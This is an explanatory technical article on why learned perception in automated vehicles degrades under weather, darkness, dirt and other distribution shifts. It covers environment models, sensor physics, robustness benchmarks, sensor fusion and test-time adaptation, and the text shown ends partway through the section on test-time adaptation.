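# Why learned vehicle and robot systems degrade in changing environments, and why models of those environments are incomplete

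## How vehicles and robots depend on assumptions about their surroundings

Automated vehicles and mobile robots sense their surroundings and choose their own movements. Neural networks now do much of this work, and developers train them on large collections of recorded driving or robot motion. The networks work well in conditions like those in the recordings, but their accuracy tends to fall in rain, in low sun or among people who drive differently. To design and test these machines, engineers also need a model of how the surroundings can affect them, and every such model is incomplete. Robotaxi recalls and service pauses in 2025 and 2026 have shown that both problems matter in practice.

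The environment here is everything outside the system that affects it: weather, road, objects, people and other machines. An environment model is any representation of what the environment can do. For cars, the system is an automated driving system (ADS), which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis within set conditions. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

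### From sensor to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and motion sensors collect raw readings. Localisation compares the readings with a map to estimate where the car is, and perception turns the readings into objects, positions and free space. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a trajectory among them, and control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Other robots have a similar structure, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides into four parts, "sense, understand, decide and act".

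Then the car moves, its sensors pick up a new view, and the chain runs again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car steers slightly too far left, its camera takes the next picture from that position.

Whether a car can stop in time depends on assumptions about detection range, road grip and the behaviour of other vehicles. Consider a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a stationary object in its lane 60 m ahead. If half a second passes between the first usable reading and the start of braking, and the dry road allows a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car covers 12.5 m before it begins to slow and another v²/2a = 625/16 ≈ 39 m while braking. It stops after about 52 m, 8 m short of the object. If the detector first picks out the object at 50 m, the car hits it. The car also hits the object if the road is wet and the tyres manage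 only 5 m/s², since braking alone then takes 62.5 m. If the object is instead another car, also travelling at 25 m/s, and it brakes, the outcome also depends on what the prediction module predicted a moment earlier that the other car would do.

### Which parts are learned

In a modular system, each module may combine hand-written code, signal processing and machine learning. Perception came to rely most on machine learning, while planning long remained rule-based. The connections between modules are a known weakness. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that a planner may work from delayed or simplified summaries of the sensor data.

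End-to-end driving is the response to that weakness. In its early form, a single network converted camera images directly into steering angles. The term has since broadened. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose learned parts developers optimise together for the final driving action, even if the system still produces intermediate maps, object lists and forecasts. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's head of research, Dragomir Anguelov, similarly describes end-to-end as a way of training that can also be used for a network with modules.

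Waymo's commercial cars, for example, use three networks, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One fuses camera, lidar and radar readings into objects. A second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Tesla went further towards a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, its 2024 release replaced the whole stack from camera to actuation and removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

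A policy is the rule that maps what a system perceives to what it does. Developers usually train a driving policy in two stages. The policy first learns to imitate recorded human driving. It then trains on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated, through reinforcement learning, in which it earns reward for good outcomes. Imitation leaves gaps where the recordings contain few examples, and reinforcement learning can fill only the gaps that a person or an automatic filter has noticed.

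An engineer can read the following distance in a hand-written planner. In a learned policy, the corresponding assumption is spread over millions of weights and comes from whatever the recorded drivers did.

### The declared limits, and what happens inside them

Makers write down some of these assumptions in the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the system. Under the draft UN rules summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic to expect. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).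 A related draft regulation on vehicle approval is still pending. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July.

An ODD specifies where and when a system is meant to operate. Engineers describe what happens there using the terms "scene" and "scenario". Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues found that people used these terms inconsistently, and defined them in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, everything that moves or could move, and the state of the system itself. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. For example, the car at 25 m/s with an object 60 m ahead is a scene. If the driver in front then brakes, swerves and stops, the whole sequence is a scenario.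 Many futures can follow from the same starting scene, and a scenario describes one of them.

According to Ulbrich and colleagues, only a simulated scene can be described completely, while a description of a real road scene is partial, uncertain and dependent on the observer's viewpoint. Some sensor readings fit no category because they are too faint to classify or come from a kind of object the designers did not consider. Ulbrich and colleagues observed that many implementations ignored such readings, which may matter for safety.

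### When the data and the road disagree

Write x for what a component takes in, say a camera image, and y for the right answer, say "stationary object in lane". The training examples come from a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing. In service the pairs come from P_use(x, y). Distribution shift is the case where

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

Developers have traditionally assumed that the distribution of the training data, P_train, equals the distribution of conditions on the road. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. An error rate measured on test data from the same collection as the training data estimates the error rate under P_train, and it applies to the road only to the extent that the two distributions match.

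The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), and the usual classification goes by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the kinds of input a system receives change, but the correct output for any given input does not. For example, a car may drive at night using a detector trained on daytime images. The correct label for a stopped lorry is the same at night, but the network trained on few similar images, so training did little to constrain its output. A loose camera mounting or fog thicker than the designers planned for has the same effect.

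Label shift is a change in how often things occur, while each thing looks the same as before. For example, the 2026 study *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* took a dataset made up mostly of straight driving and resampled it so that sharp turns became common. Label shift can cause errors because, by Bayes' rule, what a sensor reading probably indicates depends on how common each possible cause is. In the running example, with invented figures, a certain faint radar return appears for 80% of stopped cars and for 10% of harmless things such as metal plates. On a road where 1 candidate in 100 is a stopped car, the probability that the return comes from a stopped car is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. Near roadworks, where 1 candidate in 10 is a stopped car, that probability is 47%. A component tuned to the first road will ignore returns near the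 roadworks that call for braking.

The third kind, concept shift, is a change in P(y|x), the right answer for a given input. Hodge and colleagues mention a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. They list it under changes of input, since vehicles, weather and road layouts look different, but the right answer also changes, because the car should now keep to the left on an empty two-way road. On black ice, a stopped object looks the same as on a dry day, but the car must brake much earlier. If the inputs included a friction sensor, ice would instead be a covariate shift. The classification therefore depends on what x contains, and real changes often combine more than one kind of shift.

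Not every shift in conditions degrades performance. Robustness is how little performance falls when conditions change, and it depends on the measure used. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used a classifier to guess which of two batches of real driving data a sample came from. When the batches came from different weeks in one region, the classifier was right 53.4% of the time, little better than chance. Data from different regions differed more. According to the paper, even a detectable shift does not necessarily affect every performance metric equally.

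### Slow, sudden and reactive change

Seasons change, lenses get scratched and tyres wear over weeks or years. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes this smooth change, in which the process that generates the data alters slightly at each step, from a transition in which an old and a new process coexist, as when a new type of scooter spreads through existing traffic. Some changes recur, like winter. Others are abrupt, as when a car travelling at 25 m/s passes from clear air into a fog bank, which can take only a second or two. The synthetic driving dataset *SHIFT* (2022) includes both speeds of change, with continuous sequences that run from day to night or from clear weather to rain and back again. Slow change leaves time to collect data and retrain, but a car entering fog has to rely on the system already on board.

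Reactive change differs in that the system's own presence causes it. Researchers call it performative prediction, after the paper *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, a navigation service forecasts the fastest route, drivers take it, and the route fills up. In the notation of *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a model with parameters θ produces the data distribution D(θ), where its error may be much higher than on its training data. The basic theory assumes that the environment has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. Drivers do remember, so traffic is harder to model than the basic theory assumes.

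*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines how human drivers cut in, using 25,906 recorded driving segments. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of a Waymo car (706 cases) and 9.57 m in front of a human-driven one (3,172 cases), and the difference remained when only cases at similar speeds were compared. The effect is modest, and it is unclear how much danger the smaller median gap adds. Gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%), and in more than nine cases out of ten the two cars were not closing on each other at the moment of entry. The recordings also cannot show whether drivers were exploiting a cautious machine or had rightly judged that it brakes reliably. In either case, a planner's safety margin calibrated on human traffic is based on the wrong distribution of gaps.

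### Four forms of environment model

The most compact environment model is a formal rule. The European Commission's regulation defines time to collision as the time left before impact if speeds do not change, which on a straight road is distance divided by relative speed. For a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary object 60 m ahead, this is 60/25 = 2.4 s. If the object is instead a car also travelling at 25 m/s, the relative speed is zero and the formula predicts no collision. But if that car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 52 m, and the car behind hits it after (60 + 52)/25 ≈ 4.5 s if it keeps its speed. The rule is exact, but it assumes that nobody brakes. Formal verification proves that a system meets its specification for every behaviour the rules allow, so it also leaves out any behaviour the rules exclude.

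A simulator contains only what its designers put in it. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) ran tests on a straight two-lane road 99 m long, with one to five pedestrians on the pavements. Some pedestrians step out at random, some step out when the car comes within a set distance, and one type plans a path that gets close to the car without lingering in the road. This simulation can produce many near misses, but none on a bend.

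Learned predictors, such as the forecasting part of Waymo's driving system, learn how their surroundings behave from recordings instead of relying on hand-coded rules. A world model generates future observations or states from past ones and the system's actions, so it can serve as a simulator. Waymo's world model (Waymo, 2026) generates encounters with a lion or a car-sized tumbleweed, and responds to the simulated car's actions. It covers a far wider range of situations than any hand-built catalogue, but it is harder to check whether a generated lion moves like a real one than whether it looks like one.

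The last form is easy to overlook because nobody builds it deliberately. Hodge and colleagues describe training data as in effect an encoding of the system's requirements. Training data with no overturned lorries amounts to a model of a world in which lorries stay upright, although no engineer wrote that assumption down or would agree to it.

### Two problems, and how they meet

A component can fail in conditions that the environment model includes. The ODD may list heavy rain and the simulator may render it, but the detector may still miss a stopped object until it is 35 m away. A component can also work in conditions that the model omits. Even if no test catalogue contains a sofa in the fast lane, the detector may mark it as an obstacle and the car may stop in time. Hodge and colleagues separate similar cases using traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car meant for Europe.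 A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not learn it from a handful of images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is well represented in the data, because of how the developers tuned the training.

Engineers can improve a car's perception and still have a simulator in which the car ahead never brakes. They can also add detail to the simulator without making a detector more accurate in the rain. But weaknesses in the component and gaps in the model are linked, because the component learns from training data that also serve as a model of the environment. One omission from the data can therefore cause both. A gap in the model can also hide a weakness in the component, because engineers do not test for a condition they never represented.

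## How weather, light and dirt degrade learned perception

Fog appears in most test catalogues, but it still degrades perception. Some of the loss occurs before the network runs, because less light from the object reaches the sensor. The rest occurs inside the network, which may fail on an image that a person can still read. More training can reduce the network's failures, but it cannot recover the missing light.

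### Cameras in fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the lens, and they scatter daylight into that path. Koschmieder's law, the standard formula, combines both effects at each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. d is the distance from the camera to the object, β measures how thick the fog is, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera.

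A dark tyre and a pale bumper on the same car have clear-air brightnesses J₁ and J₂. Fog reduces both by the factor t, the fraction of light that reaches the camera, and adds the same scattered light, A(1 − t), to each. The camera therefore records a difference of (J₁ − J₂)t. Because t falls exponentially with distance, so does contrast.

Weather services describe fog by visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to some threshold ε. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) relates visibility V to the fog's extinction coefficient β by V = −ln ε/β. With ε at 2% and a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.039 per metre, and an object 60 m ahead keeps about 10% of its contrast. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses a 5% threshold, which lowers β to about 0.030 per metre, and the same object keeps about 17%. Two test reports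 that both specify "100 m visibility" can therefore describe fogs of different density.

The car from the earlier example, travelling at 25 m/s, needs 52 m to stop on a dry road. Suppose its detector needs at least a fifth of the clear-air contrast (an invented figure). In the thicker of the two fogs, it first detects an object ahead at ln 5/0.039 ≈ 41 m, and the car hits the object. To stop in time, the car would already have had to slow to about 22 m/s (79 km/h).

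The formula treats A as constant across the image, an assumption that *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) says is generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. The usual form also assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks.

### Darkness, glare and dirt

A camera pixel counts photons, and a count of N fluctuates by about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore also about √N, so a scene with a hundredth of the light has a tenth of the ratio. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture. At 25 m/s, the car moves 0.8 m during a 1/30-second exposure.

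Glare occurs when too much light reaches the camera. Each pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge, and a low sun fills many pixels to that limit. Above it, all brightnesses produce the same reading, so later processing cannot recover the differences. Stray light inside the lens also reduces contrast among pixels that are not full.

Dirt, ice and water droplets on a lens, unlike fog, block the same part of the picture at every distance. A car 1.8 m wide and 60 m away spans only 1.7 degrees of the camera's view, so a small smear can hide it, and the smear is still there in the next frame. Blocked lenses are common in bad-weather recordings. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, examined the camera images in the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset of real driving in varied weather, and rated 21 sequences as clean, 28 as partly obscured and 9 as so obscured that no object was visible.

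### Lidar and radar

Lidar sends out its own light, so it works in the dark. In fog, however, the pulse has to pass through the droplets on the way out and back, and the fraction that survives at range R is e^(−2βR), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient. If β is the same for the laser as for visible light, then in fog with 100 m visibility about 1% of the pulse survives the round trip to an object 60 m away, or about 3% if visibility is defined by a 5% contrast threshold instead of 2%. The echo also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air.

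Fog droplets also reflect light back to the lidar. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, describe a common simulation method that computes one return from the solid object and another from the fog, then keeps the stronger. When the fog's return is stronger, the lidar reports a point in empty air and misses the object behind it.

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often lidar loses vehicles in fog. They parked vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar, released machine-made fog in between, and recorded the full light signal over 7,527 frames. Typical lidars keep only the two or three strongest peaks along each ray. In the hardest condition, where fog cut the vehicles' reflections to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the vehicle was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the rays that should have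 hit it, compared with 65.8% in the moderate condition. Some of this loss comes from the sensor's processing, because peak selection can discard weak echoes that are present in the raw signal. The tests used one lidar and patchy artificial fog at short range, so the results don't reliably show how far a commercial lidar can detect objects on a foggy motorway.

Radar keeps most of its range in fog. A 77 GHz automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, and *FogDrive* treats the resulting signal loss as negligible. Radar also measures speed directly. However, its resolution is coarse, and echoes that bounce off several surfaces can produce false objects. It cannot detect the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Park and colleagues report that in severe weather, radar as well as lidar may return only a few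 points from an object.

### Why a network fails on a picture a person can read

In the fog formula, the contrast between tyre and bumper is smaller but still there. A person adjusts to this, but a trained network has fixed weights and can miss the edge, as a simple case shows. The early layers of an image network contain filters that respond to edges. Such a filter adds up pixel values with weights that sum to zero, so the uniform veil A(1 − t) cancels and the response is t times its clear-air value. The network then subtracts a threshold learned in training and replaces any negative result with zero. If the clear-air response is 1.0 and the threshold is 0.2, the output is 0.8. In fog with t = 0.1, the response is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the later layers receive no trace of the edge even though it is in the image.

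A network can also learn the wrong cue, because training reinforces anything that predicts the label in the training data, even if it has little to do with the object. In daytime recordings, a dark shadow on the road is a good sign of a car above it. At night the shadow is gone and the car appears as a pair of lights. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which found that image networks rely heavily on surface texture and that this makes them less robust when conditions change. Texture is also among the first things that rain, blur and noise remove.

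The network's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities depend on the differences between the scores, and the calculation does not measure how closely the input resembles the training data. An image unlike the training data can therefore still produce one dominant score, which gives that class a high probability.

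The error in confidence scores varies widely between detectors. Mahin and colleagues grouped detections by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the average gap was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. For three YOLO detectors, which find objects in a single pass, the gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition.

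This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the measure covers only the objects a detector reports. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the three YOLO models, found 55% of pedestrians on clear days but only 36% at night. The share of its pedestrian detections that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Its confidence scores for those detections remained about right, but the pedestrians it missed received no score.

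### A bound on the error in new conditions

Learning theory offers a limit on how bad the error can get. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known version in 2010. For a yes-or-no classifier h, such as "stopped object or not", it can be written as

err_use(h) ≤ err_train(h) + D + λ.

The first term on the right is the error under training conditions. The divergence D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers the network could represent, between how often the two disagree under training conditions and how often they disagree in use. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of errors under training conditions and in use that any single classifier the network could represent could achieve.

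To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so err_use(h) is at most err_use(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in training plus D. They disagree in training only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most err_train(h) + err_train(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

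In a made-up example, a detector errs on 4% of clear images, the divergence is 30 percentage points and the joint error is 3%. These add up to an upper bound of 37% on its error in fog. The bound is a worst case, so the actual error might be only 5%.

The ceiling also has limited practical use. Estimating λ takes labelled examples from the new conditions, which the engineer lacks. If a large network is flexible enough to represent two classifiers that agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one, D is 1 and the ceiling exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. Many adaptation methods try to reduce D by making the internal features of foggy and clear images similar. This may erase the features that distinguish a stopped car from a road sign, which raises λ because no classifier working from what remains can do well. Where fog has removed the information altogether, λ is high whatever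 the method. The error is also an average, so a detector can stay well under the ceiling and still miss every instance of a rare hazard, such as an overturned lorry.

### Measured losses on real roads

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them without adaptation on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. Compared with clear BDD100K images, scores fell by 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night.

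The night result is less reliable because the score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and pedestrians, but the night images contain 2,000 cars, 57 buses and only 22 trucks. Buses and trucks therefore make up half of the overall score. All three YOLO models found five of the 22 trucks. The night loss was still large for cars alone (22 to 34%) and for pedestrians (35 to 49%).

The study also has no clear-weather images from ACDC, so the images it compares differ in place and camera as well as weather. The near-zero loss in fog could mean that these detectors cope well with fog, that the foggy scenes were easier in other ways, or that the fog was thin at the distances where most of the labelled objects stood.

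In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors, all trained on clear-weather data, on 2,050 scans from snowy roads in northern Michigan and sorted the scans by how much snow was in the air. All five detected cars better in heavier snowfall, so a developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that heavy snow is safe. But removing the snow points from the data raised average precision by a mean of 6.72%, which shows that the falling snow itself did harm. The trend remained after the snow points were removed. Cars in the snowier scans returned more laser points (the correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82), probably because snow lying on the bodywork makes a car slightly bigger and scatters the laser more evenly than polished paint does. It is unknown whether snow also makes pedestrians easier to detect.

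### A stop sign in two thousand simulated scenes

In a simulator, an engineer can change the weather and keep everything else the same. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at NIST, the US standards institute. A simulated car drove towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five detectors, all trained on everyday photographs, looked for the sign. They passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the distance it needed to stop comfortably on dry asphalt. The first round covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, and a second added 1,056 harsher ones.

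Fog density and a low sun had the largest effects among the weather settings. Many scenes caused no trouble, and the worst failures combined bad weather with something in front of the sign. When a parked ambulance partly covered the sign in clear weather, detection confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 m, then fell to 0.55 as the car came closer. A planner that starts braking at 0.68 might release the brakes at 0.55.

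The test was lenient in rain because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance in every scene, although by their own formula the car would need about twice as far on slippery wet asphalt. Detecting a sign at 30 m passes the test but would be too late on such a road. They acknowledge that the simulator's weather is simplified and its pictures are not photorealistic, so the confidence figures may not carry over to real roads. Their two runs with a real car tested obstruction, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. In the run at 25 mph, all five detectors wrongly gave the sign a probability near zero at the stopping distance.

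### How well synthetic weather predicts real weather

Most robustness tests simply apply filters to ordinary photographs. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established this method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur, snow and fog. The method is useful only if models that perform well on the filtered images also perform well in real weather.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They took many models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear street scenes, and scored each on filtered Cityscapes images and on the real bad weather of ACDC. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.76. By condition the picture was uneven:

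| Synthetic filter | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the filters are a reliable substitute overall, making it unnecessary to collect images in real bad weather. Their own figures hardly support that for fog and night. The fog filter's correlation of 0.35 means that it accounts for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog, and a filter that imitates frost on a window is a better predictor. This may be because the ImageNet-C fog filter adds random haze regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects and leaves nearby ones clear. The brightness filter makes pictures lighter, so it was unlikely to predict much about how models perform in the dark.

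Even the 0.87 for snow applies only to comparisons between models. It can help a developer choose the more robust of two networks, but not predict how many pedestrians the chosen network will miss in a snowstorm.

### Training on bad weather, and training on more of everything

The obvious remedy is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Mohamed and Huang wrote software that adds fog to images by estimating the distance of every pixel and applying Koschmieder's law. It also produces matching lidar data. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established method 93% of the time. Using 270,000 images from Waymo's open dataset, Mohamed and Huang found that training on a mixture of fog densities matched training on a single density while using a quarter less data.

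Training on the synthetic fog improved detection in real fog only slightly. Detectors trained first on the synthetic fog and then, with standard settings, on real foggy images did worse than detectors trained on the real images alone. With a learning rate ten times higher in the second stage, which let the network move further from what it had learned from the synthetic images, they did better, but by at most 0.0117 in mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. Evidently, synthetic fog can look right to people and still be of little use for training detectors. Lidar simulators have a comparable gap. According to Yang and Bos, they typically model snow in the air but leave out the snow lying on cars.

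Training on real bad-weather images helps more, but accuracy still varies by condition. *LiDSeg* (2026) lists scores for RefineNet, a segmentation network trained on ACDC's own labelled images. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 69% in rain and 66% in both fog and snow, but 56% at night, although the training data included night images. Harder scenes may explain part of that gap. The gap is also consistent with darkness removing information that no training can restore.

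The other hope is larger pretrained models, which learn general visual features from huge image collections before anyone trains them on driving. *ICM* (2026) adapted networks from clear Cityscapes scenes to ACDC using unlabelled bad-weather images, and found that DINOv3, a pretrained model from Meta, gave a much stronger starting point than the previous standard network. *U-SEG* (2026) tested the earlier DINOv2 on Cityscapes, where it trailed ResNet50, a far older and simpler network, even after longer training and several other attempts to improve it. On a more varied dataset of everyday scenes, a small DINOv2 model easily outperformed ResNet50. *U-SEG*'s explanation is that Cityscapes is too uniform. If so, adapting a broad model with narrow driving data may remove some of the breadth that made it attractive.

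### Cameras alone, or sensors that fail differently

Tesla relies on cameras and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, defended this in August 2025 by arguing that extra sensors make a car less safe, because when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, it is unclear which to trust. The company also points out that people drive with their eyes and that roads were built for human drivers.

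Waymo and others who combine cameras, lidar and radar reply that every sensor fails in some conditions, but those conditions differ between sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one stopped object in 50. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object once in 2,500 cases. If the misses share a cause, the figure can be as high as once in 50. Whether independence is plausible depends on the physics described above. Darkness blinds a camera but doesn't affect lidar. Fog weakens both because its droplets scatter both visible light and the lidar's laser light, so radar is the more useful addition to a camera in fog.

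Park and colleagues provide evidence that bears on both arguments. They started with two existing detectors that combine lidar and radar, added a camera, and tested them on the K-Radar sequences. In one version the network simply merged the camera's features with the rest. In another it first estimated how reliable each part of the image was and turned down the unreliable parts. The scores are average precision for cars as seen from above, in percent:

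| Detector and state of camera image | Lidar and radar only | Camera merged in | Camera weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, clean | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| L4DR, partly obscured | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| L4DR, fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, clean | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF, partly obscured | 73.0 | 65.5 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF, fully obscured | 38.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 |

Musk's worry has some basis. A sensor that supplies bad data can make a system perform worse than it would without that sensor, and 3D-LRF lost eight points when its camera was blocked. In this case, however, the camera was at fault. Weighting sensors by reliability removed nearly all of the harm and kept the benefit when the view was clear.

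When Park and colleagues trained L4DR to estimate the image's reliability using only detection accuracy, it did worse overall than with plain merging. It improved only once they supplied labels for clean and blocked images. The method therefore handles a failure that its designers had anticipated, and only in the camera. It is also slower. The full version of L4DR processed 4.2 frames a second, compared with 5.4 without a camera, so a car at 25 m/s would travel 6.0 m between frames instead of 4.7 m.

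General-purpose models do not yet make this judgement well without further training. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on camera images from K-Radar, together with lidar and radar data drawn as maps from above. Asked which sensor gave the most reliable view of an object, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 28% of the time and GPT-5 19%. Both nearly always chose a cautious action when visibility was poor (99.8% and 92%), but they were much weaker at judging whether a given trajectory was safe (72% and 54%). Scores did not always fall in worse weather, and GPT-5 judged visibility better in sleet than in normal conditions. Most such models have been trained on few lidar or radar maps, so the test may understate what they could learn. When Yan and colleagues trained a small open model on this kind of data, its average score on the visibility questions rose from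 44% to 65%.

The K-Radar comparison does not settle the dispute, because it includes no camera-only system, counts only cars, and measures detection, whereas Tesla's claim is about crashes and about networks trained on far more driving. The comparison does show that engineers can reduce disagreement between sensors. A camera-only car avoids such disagreement, but it has no other kind of sensor to use when fog, glare or dirt blinds its cameras. It has to detect the problem and slow down or hand over to the driver, and US regulators have been investigating whether Tesla's system warns drivers in time.

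## Adapting a model to changing conditions after training

Engineers can change a model after training in two ways. In test-time adaptation, the system adjusts its own weights while it operates, using unlabelled inputs. In retraining, the maker collects recordings from vehicles in service, trains a new version on them and sends it to the fleet. Retraining is far slower than adaptation, which can respond within seconds, but it lets engineers test the result.

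### Learning without labels

On the road, nobody tells a network whether its last answer was right. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the network's own uncertainty as a substitute. They measured it by entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and that heavier image corruption raised entropy. They therefore trained the network to lower its entropy, expecting errors to fall as well.

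Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights. Such a layer takes a filter's responses x, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β, so its output is γ(x − μ)/σ + β. For each batch of images, the method has four steps:

1. Compute μ and σ from the current batch, replacing the values from training.
2. Predict class probabilities for every image.
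3. Compute the entropy of those predictions.
4. Move γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch.

The first step alone can undo some of the effect of fog. In the earlier example, fog cut an edge filter's response from 1.0 to 0.1, below the threshold applied next. If fog multiplies every response by t, it also multiplies μ and σ by t, so the normalized response (tx − tμ)/(tσ) equals its clear-air value, (x − μ)/σ. Real fog dims distant objects more than near ones, so the cancellation is only partial. Dividing by a smaller σ also amplifies sensor noise.

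On ImageNet-C, the benchmark of filtered photographs, Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone. But when Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the network's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### How confident errors take over

The entropy step has no access to the truth, as a yes-or-no detector shows. Let p be the probability it gives to "stopped object" and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the score behind that probability. Differentiating the entropy gives

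dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p).

To lower the entropy, the update raises z if z is positive and lowers it if z is negative. If the network gives a stopped car p = 0.7, the update correctly moves p towards 1, but if it gives the car p = 0.4, the update moves p towards 0 and makes the network more confident that the lane is clear. All images share γ and β, so this mistaken update also affects later images. More stopped cars then get a p below 0.5, and their updates lower p further.

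The objective does not stop this process, because a network that gives every input the same answer with full certainty has zero entropy. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes this collapse, in which the model predicts a single class for every input.

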